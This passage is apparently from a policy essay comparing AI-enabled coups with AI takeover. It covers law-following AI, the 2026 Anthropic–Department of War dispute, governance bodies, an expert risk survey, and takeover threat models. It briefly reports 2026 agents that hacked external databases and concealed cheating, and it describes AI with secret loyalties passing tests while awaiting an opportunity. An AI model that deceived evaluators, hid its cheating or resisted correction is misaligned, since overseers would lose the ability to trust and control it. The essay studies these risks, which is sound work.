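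A leader could try to remove these limits before seizing power. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable limits would help. They also argue that nobody knows who will be in a position to stage a coup, which gives even powerful people a reason to support the limits now. This argument will weaken if one company or government gets far ahead, because its leader will then know that they would probably be the one in that position.

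### AI that obeys the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, develops one of these rules further. It argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, should refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Courts can punish a person who gives an illegal order, but that won't deter a president who expects to control the courts. An AI that refuses the order could keep it from being carried out. Programmers wouldn't have to translate every statute into code, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

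The difficulty is whose reading of the law counts when the government itself breaks it. Suppose a president orders AI police to arrest the opposition's leaders under an emergency decree, and a supreme court full of his allies upholds the decree. *AI-enabled coups* considers several ways to train the AI for such cases:

- **Follow what the authors of its rules intended.** This would give the authors too much power, because they might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text.
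- **Follow the courts.** The AI would make the arrests. Complete obedience to a court would even let the judges take over the country. Today, soldiers would probably ignore a court that claimed the powers of president and parliament.
- **Use its own judgement.** The AI might refuse, but it might also act on a legal loophole that nobody had foreseen.

A fourth option is for the AI to predict what the judges would decide if they acted in good faith. This seems best when the violation is obvious, as when a president cancels an election, but honest judges often disagree about emergency powers. An AI could decline to act until people settle the matter, but that also helps whoever is already winning. Davidson and colleagues are most confident that developers should test models on an enormous number of strange cases before anyone relies on them.

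### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic and the American government fought over who decides how the armed forces may use an AI model. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The company refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

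In January, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told it to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to a later court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* reports that officials also considered overriding the restrictions with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

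The dispute was about uses of AI that might be lawful but that Anthropic considered unacceptable, not about military work in general. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that using AI to defend democracies was of existential importance, and that the department already used Claude widely, for example to analyse intelligence. American agencies have bought people's location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant, so a promise to stay within the law doesn't rule out all mass surveillance.

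The department argued that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful military order. Emil Michael, a senior official there, said after a court victory that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Thayer (2026) defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepting that a company may decline the government's business but arguing that the armed forces can't plan properly if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system they depend on.

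Two courts ruled differently under two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic because the first law covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department under the second law, which covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive, and that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

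The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. In the meantime, the department can exclude Claude, and by September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers.

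The department reasonably worried that a weapon could unexpectedly refuse to work and get soldiers killed, but it could have dealt with that by ending the contract. The designation also barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Seventeen former national security officials argued in a court filing that developers can't maintain safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

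The case shows that two of the measures in the table, contract terms and multiple suppliers, can conflict. Davidson and colleagues like contract terms partly because a government can't change them on its own. But a government with several suppliers can replace any that insists on strict terms, so contracts will restrain it only if all the leading developers demand similar terms or the legislature turns them into law. The ruling may also make law-following AI harder to sell to the department. A model that refuses unlawful orders is compatible with an "any lawful use" clause, but if the department and the developer disagreed about whether an order was lawful, the majority's reasoning could let the department treat the refusal as a security risk.

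Nobody had elected Anthropic to decide how the country fights wars or monitors its citizens. Hegseth answered to an elected president, but the public had not voted on using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons either. Congress could settle the question by passing laws on both.

### Trustees, evaluators and a voluntary accord

Anthropic's own leaders are subject to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and gradually gain the power to choose most of its directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, so anyone can become a shareholder, including people who care only about profit. The trustees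 also act through directors, who may learn of a plot too late if executives control what they are told.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's company. However, when the 2025 restructuring took effect, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. A board's legal power to remove a chief executive is also limited by the company's need for its staff. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. If AI did the employees' work, they could no longer use the threat of a walkout to pressure the board or a chief executive who ignored it.

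Outside evaluators could tell other people what an AI company was doing. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for AI companies to let such evaluators work inside them and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could examine unreleased models, where a dangerous lead would appear first. But they would restrain executives only if they could report their findings to someone with the power to act, and if the company couldn't remove them for it.

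On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could help against a chief executive who secretly builds AI loyal to them, but the accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. It also puts no comparable limits on the government, so it does nothing to stop a president who wants AI that obeys only him. Trump said he would choose the person who oversees the accord.

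### Why should the people affected have a say?

All these arrangements leave decisions to executives, trustees and officials. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of reason for giving the people AI affects a say.

One reason to consult the people affected by an AI system is that doing so leads to better decisions. People who claim benefits know which questions on a form are confusing, so a fraud-detection system designed with their help might accuse fewer innocent people. But if experts or an AI adviser made better decisions without consulting anyone, the same reasoning would support ending consultation.

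Wielinga and Buijsman put more weight on the relationships between people. Following Young, they argue that people who control an important system dominate those it affects, unless those people have some control in return. For example, civil servants in Dutch municipalities have developed systems for checking benefit claims when elected politicians had not chosen the policy. Even if such a system is accurate, claimants can object that nobody who answers to them decided to use it.

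An experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) gives this view some support. Groups of people used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining how it worked didn't make them think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Apparently, people valued having a say even when they didn't use it. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that the participants may instead have tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm's division was already the best. The experiment also measured what people consider fair, and they could be wrong.

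Taking part requires time and money, and people whom society already treats badly often have the least of both. A company might also set up a committee of affected people mainly to help it sell its product. Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants, taking their views seriously, and finding other ways to represent people who can't take part.

### Competence, speed, majorities and secrecy

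Most voters don't know how to audit an AI model. Democracies already deal with this kind of problem in medicine and aviation, where elected politicians set the aims and experts work out how to meet them. Voters can decide whether the police may use armed robots, because that is mainly a question about values. But their answer should depend partly on how often the robots would shoot the wrong person, and they have to trust experts to estimate that, many of whom may work for the manufacturer.

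Democratic institutions are also slow. Anthropic and the department fell out in February 2026, and the courts had not finally settled the dispute by late November. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it was reluctant to manage the department's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. Slowness is a good reason not to ask a committee to approve each military decision, but a much weaker objection to rules that a legislature makes in advance, or to requiring several signatures before someone changes what an entire robot army will obey.

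A majority can also use AI against a minority, for example by voting for a surveillance system that watches only one ethnic group. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that an elected government can still order an oppressive system. They want affected groups to have representatives whose views get proper weight, but a majority can listen carefully and still outvote them. The minority also needs rights that courts will enforce, and AI police that obey the courts.

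The security objection to sharing control is that every additional overseer might leak a dangerous model or let a spy steal it. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish sharing with several trusted bodies from publishing to everyone. Giving a second or third body access makes a secret coup much harder, but once thousands of people have access, each new user adds little further protection and might be a terrorist.

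### Many developers or one public body?

The strongest case for putting the most advanced AI under one public body is that rival developers have reasons to neglect safety in order to win. A single project could spend more time on testing and guard its models better against foreign spies. A parliament could also supervise one project more easily than a dozen companies.

But outsiders would find it even harder to detect a hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues add that the government would depend on one supplier for everything, and that the project would have no competitors to push it into sharing its best systems. Public ownership doesn't guarantee public control. The head of government might already command the army, and might also appoint the project's director and control what parliament learns about it.

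Dean Ball wants a balance between one dominant power and complete decentralisation. He compares a free society to a solar system, where large bodies keep one another in place and none swallows the rest, and he says the American founders made the same comparison. He works for one of the companies that would keep its power under such a balance. The comparison also leaves open how many developers there should be and how strong the state should be.

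A reasonable compromise is for several developers to build the systems, while public bodies can inspect them and forbid particular uses. If a government merged the projects, Davidson and colleagues would want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the combined project, and several organisations to sell access to its models. They would also want no single official to have too much power within it.

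Dividing control among several companies isn't enough to keep people safe. Ana's country already has four firms. If they agree on what to do, she is no safer than with one, unless a parliament or court can overrule them and the AI systems will obey its decision.

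## How does injustice among people compare with harm from AI itself?

Suppose the parliament in Ana's country can hire a hundred AI specialists. The specialists could try to stop the four owners from seizing the state or the AI systems from escaping everyone's control. Working on either danger would leave parliament less time for taxes and benefits. The table compares the three problems.

| | Unequal shares in a working democracy | Permanent rule by a few people | AI takeover |
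|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Already present, and could get much worse | Disputed, with no direct evidence | Disputed, with no direct evidence |
| Worst case | Severe poverty in a rich country | Mass killing or endless oppression | Human extinction |
| Can people reverse it? | Yes, through elections and taxes | Perhaps, if the rulers die, quarrel or lose control of their AI | Probably not |
| Who works on it | Many economists, parties and campaigners | Very few specialists | More specialists than work on rule by a few |
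| Who wrongs people | Governments that could prevent it and don't | The rulers and their helpers | People who knowingly took the risk |

### What 272 experts expected

Neither kind of takeover has happened, so estimates of their likelihood rest on judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

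The experts estimated how much harm each risk they knew about might cause by 2030, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody took extra precautions, then assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, along with misaligned AI.

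| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Below the top five | About 17% | 9% |

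Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, close behind the top three. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is about the same as that of misaligned AI, since the margin of error on the 18% estimate runs from 12% to 25%.

These figures are not the probabilities of a coup and an AI takeover. The study's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so a monopoly that cost its customers $100 billion might count as a catastrophe. Some of the danger from misaligned AI also falls under "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm both from AI systems and from people who misuse them. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the probabilities,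 because the categories overlap.

The severity scores can't show which takeover would be worse either. The top level covers everything from a $100 billion loss to human extinction, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts who volunteer for such a survey may also be unusually worried. In tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, forecasters estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of one by 2030. The study is good evidence that many specialists take both dangers seriously, but it gives little reason to rank one above the other.

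### When harm from AI is an injustice

An injustice requires someone who is morally responsible for it. If a misaligned AI cut off a city's water, it would commit an injustice only if AI systems can be morally responsible, which is disputed. But the victims could accuse the people who built the system or allowed its use, if those people knew or should have known of the danger.

People who risk an AI disaster may have acted unjustly even if the disaster never happens. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he passed, because he endangered them for his own convenience. Sober drivers endanger others too, but nearly everyone benefits from the roads and follows the same rules, and an injured person can sue. If a company builds an AI system that it believes has a 5% chance of killing everyone, everyone on Earth bears the risk while the company's owners receive most of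 the profit, and no one would be alive to sue if the disaster happened.

The Delphi study found a similar mismatch. The experts rated AI users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but assigned them little responsibility for preventing those risks. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. One expert noted that developers could earn trillions of dollars if they succeed, but would never be held liable if their systems caused human extinction.

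A reasonable standard for imposing a risk is that the people exposed to it have representatives who can refuse, that developers take the precautions those people would insist on, and that everyone who shares the danger also shares the gains. Requiring the consent of everyone affected would be too strict, because any single person could then veto a new power station or vaccine. An elected parliament could accept a risk for its own citizens, but it has no authority to accept one for people abroad. Developers might escape blame for a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, but executives who have publicly warned about the danger can't use that excuse.

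Injustice is only part of what would be bad about an AI takeover. If an AI ruled everyone and treated them all alike, no person would rank above any other, and people might have equal shares of resources. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people and prevent all later lives, but people who never exist have no claims of justice. So someone can think extinction is the worst possible outcome without thinking it is the worst injustice.

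### Two takeovers with similar paths

Davidson argues that AI-enabled coups and AI takeovers would happen in much the same way. In both, developers build AI that is far better than people at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and institutions come to rely on it. The systems then use their position to pursue their own goals, in a takeover, or to help the person they obey, in a coup. A system that secretly serves an executive would also behave much like one with secret goals of its own, since both have to pass the same tests and wait for an opportunity.

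A coup could also turn into an AI takeover, because a plotter who relies on AI instead of people has few people to help monitor the AI.

In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar, who wrote 80,000 Hours's overview of power concentration, describes two reasons why some people see little point in separating human from AI takeover. The first is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so it might be impossible to tell at the time which kind was happening. For example, a president might believe he was in charge while his AI systems were using him until they no longer needed him. The second is that even if it later became clear who was in control, most of the future's value would have been lost either way.

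Injustice among people and harm from AI itself are hard to tell apart, which is a good reason to prepare for both. But they have different causes, and solving alignment would prevent only harm from AI itself. The claim that most of the value would be lost either way assumes the two outcomes are about equally bad, which is disputed.

Davidson considers coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. In the comments on *New 80k problem profile*, an employee of Coefficient, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, wrote about what the "first 50 people" in the field should expect. If a thousand people worked on AI takeover and fifty on power concentration, another fifty would double the smaller group but enlarge the larger one by only 5%. The most promising projects in the smaller field are also less likely to be taken. This is a good reason to hire more people to work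 on power concentration, but not to move everyone there.

### Would a human ruler be better than a misaligned AI?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse. He calls the paper a rough research note and isn't confident in its conclusions.

He starts by observing that AI models already behave better than people in many ways, being more patient, honest and unselfish. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers reward models for being kind and helpful. Developers can also watch a model's behaviour much more closely than a society can watch its members.

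However, an AI that seized power would not be typical. Suppose we score the values of people and AI systems, with higher scores for better values. People average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. AI systems average 60, with a standard deviation of 30 because we know much less about what they will want. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and only people and AI systems scoring below 30 would seize power, the human rulers would average about 26 and the AI rulers about 14. The AI rulers would be worse on average, even though AI systems as a whole score higher than people.

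Davidson thinks this overstates the danger from AI, because someone with good aims may still be willing to seize power to achieve them. Developers try to make models accept human control and to give them good values. If an AI took over, developers would have failed to make it accept control, but they might still have had some success in giving it good values.

People who seize power are more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some might want revenge or enjoy cruelty. An AI with strange goals would have no obvious reason to torture anyone. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over the world to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, although a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid many of them.

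There are also strong reasons to prefer the human ruler. Nearly all people value friendship, love and pleasure, and a ruler who already has everything has less reason to harm others. Davidson accepts that future AI systems may be trained mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success rather than kindness. An AI with the resulting drives might fill the future with efficient activity that is worth nothing to anyone. The OpenAI agents that hacked outside databases and covered up their cheating in 2026 fit this worry better than they fit his description of models in early 2025.

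In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people who had considered the question earlier thought human takeover would probably be better than AI takeover on average. Hadshar mentions a more hopeful argument, that any dictator would reflect on morality and end up pursuing the good. One of her readers adds that even a selfish ruler would soon run out of things to buy for himself and could spend the rest on others. But a single ruler might have very peculiar values or never reflect on them, and a ruler who enjoys being obeyed may not want to help people become independent of him.

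Whether a human or an AI ruler would be worse depends mostly on how likely a misaligned AI would be to kill everyone. A human ruler would probably want some people to survive, while an AI might have no use for any. A human ruler can also change his mind or die, although AI systems that kept enforcing his orders could make his rule permanent. So someone who thinks a misaligned AI would probably cause extinction should prefer the human, while someone who expects it to have roughly human values might reasonably agree with Davidson. Neither ruler would be just, because everyone would be subject to a power they couldn't challenge.

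### Policies that trade one danger against the other

An obedient AI is less likely to act against everyone but more useful to a would-be dictator. An AI trained to resist bad orders might refuse to help him, but it might also resist people trying to correct its mistakes. A sensible compromise is an AI that refuses to take part in a coup but doesn't fight back. It would also let people retrain it or switch it off through a process no single person controls.

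Merging all advanced AI research into one well-guarded project would reduce racing between developers but concentrate power. Suppose the merger cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 10% to 6% but raises the risk of a human takeover from 2% to 8%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the merger makes things worse, because the total risk rises from 12% to 14%. If a human takeover is half as bad as an AI takeover, the merger is a slight improvement, because the weighted total falls from 11% to 10%. People who agree on the probabilities can therefore disagree about the policy. A merger within one country also wouldn't end that country's race with others, and might speed it up.

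Some people go further and argue that a coup might be good if it ended the race to build AI. If an AI takeover would destroy everything of value and a human takeover only a tenth of it, then a guaranteed human takeover would be better than a 20% risk of an AI takeover. But a person can seize and keep power only if his AI systems obey him, which suggests that alignment was working and that an AI takeover was already unlikely. If the risk was really 5%, the coup made things worse. It also might not end the race, because other countries could still be competing.

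Open release spreads power, at least among people with enough chips to run the models. Outsiders can inspect the models, and no company can cut off users' access. But criminals and terrorists get the same models and can often remove the safeguards, and developers can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The case for open release is therefore strong for models that can't help anyone cause mass harm, but much weaker for more dangerous ones.

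Amodei's September 2026 essay also proposed that AI companies coordinate the pace of progress. A slowdown would give researchers more time to make systems safe and parliaments more time to decide who may control them. Its effect on the distribution of power would depend on whom it covered. If only the leading companies stopped for a year, the developers of open-weight models, who are only months behind, would probably catch up, which would spread both power and dangerous abilities. If the rules also stopped smaller companies from catching up, the leaders would keep their position. Rivals that meet to agree on the speed of research might also fix prices or keep out new competitors.

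A government could reduce this problem by setting the limits itself and letting any company continue if it met the same safety standard. One participant in the Delphi study suggested that developers could instead form a jointly owned insurance company. Since each would pay for the others' accidents, they would have a reason to check one another's safety. Newcomers would need a right to join on equal terms, or the insurer could become another way to exclude them.

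In the discussion of *New 80k problem profile*, a reader called for a ban on superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that weaker AI might already allow dangerous concentrations of power, so a ban meant to prevent them might have to start much earlier. A ban on superintelligence alone could therefore prevent the worst AI takeovers but still let a president replace his soldiers and officials with AI.

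### Measures that help with both

Several measures would reduce both dangers without forcing a choice between them:

- Audits for secret loyalties could also find a goal that nobody intended.
- Records that developers keep to detect a plotter could also show an AI system acting on its own.
- Companies can report who is using which AI abilities and how much computing power they are using. Hadshar thinks this kind of transparency would help against several routes to concentrated power, and it could also reveal an AI system using computing power without permission.
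- Strong security can stop thieves from copying a model, and can stop an insider or a hacker from secretly changing it or pretending to be someone it obeys.
- Developers can avoid making versions of a model that follow any instruction. If they need one to test for dangerous abilities, they can delete it afterwards.

How well these measures work depends on who carries them out. A president who fears a coup by an AI company could use that fear to justify putting his own allies in charge of its audits. This would reduce the company's threat to him but make him more dangerous to everyone else.

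Davidson also sees a political advantage in considering the two dangers together. People who doubt that AI will ever have goals of its own may still believe that a politician or executive would abuse it, so they might support the same precautions.

### Does talk of extinction distract from injustice?

James O'Sullivan's essay "The Politics of Superintelligence" argues that talk of a future catastrophe distracts from harm AI is already causing. Such talk can also benefit AI companies. If the main danger is a machine of almost unlimited power, the people building it may seem like the only ones qualified to control it, and complaints about surveillance or working conditions may seem minor.

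Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and job losses. Throughout, participants were more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Gilardi concludes that public debate should not treat the two kinds of risk as alternatives.

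This is good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. But reading a headline in a survey is very different from following the news for years, and the experiments didn't test what governments, journalists or donors do. Parliaments have limited time to debate AI, and a researcher who studies extinction can't spend the same hours studying welfare algorithms. O'Sullivan could be right about these trade-offs, and right that fear of catastrophe increases the companies' influence, even if the public remains just as worried about present harms.

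Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not led to sustained action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. People who campaign against extinction therefore have a practical reason to work with those who campaign against present injustices, though how well a message works is not evidence of which danger is greater.

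The usual reply to O'Sullivan is that nobody's share of AI's gains will matter if everyone is dead. This is true, and it is a strong reason to put survival first when a policy forces a choice between survival and fairness. Almost nobody should want a tax that made incomes fairer but raised the risk of extinction by 1%.

Such conflicts seem rare, however. Paying Ana a guaranteed income doesn't make AI more likely to escape control, and auditing models doesn't make her poorer. Even if survival comes first, there is reason to work on other problems before the danger has passed, because the risk of extinction may never fall to zero and a small group could make its power permanent in the meantime. People might also survive an AI takeover, and how they were treated would still matter.

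An unfair division of the gains from AI can make extinction more likely. Suppose the owners of a new AI system in Ana's country decide when to use it. The system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise it will make the owners a thousand times richer and leave Ana's income unchanged. Some owners might accept that risk. Ana would want them to wait until the system was much safer, because she faces the same chance of death and gains nothing.
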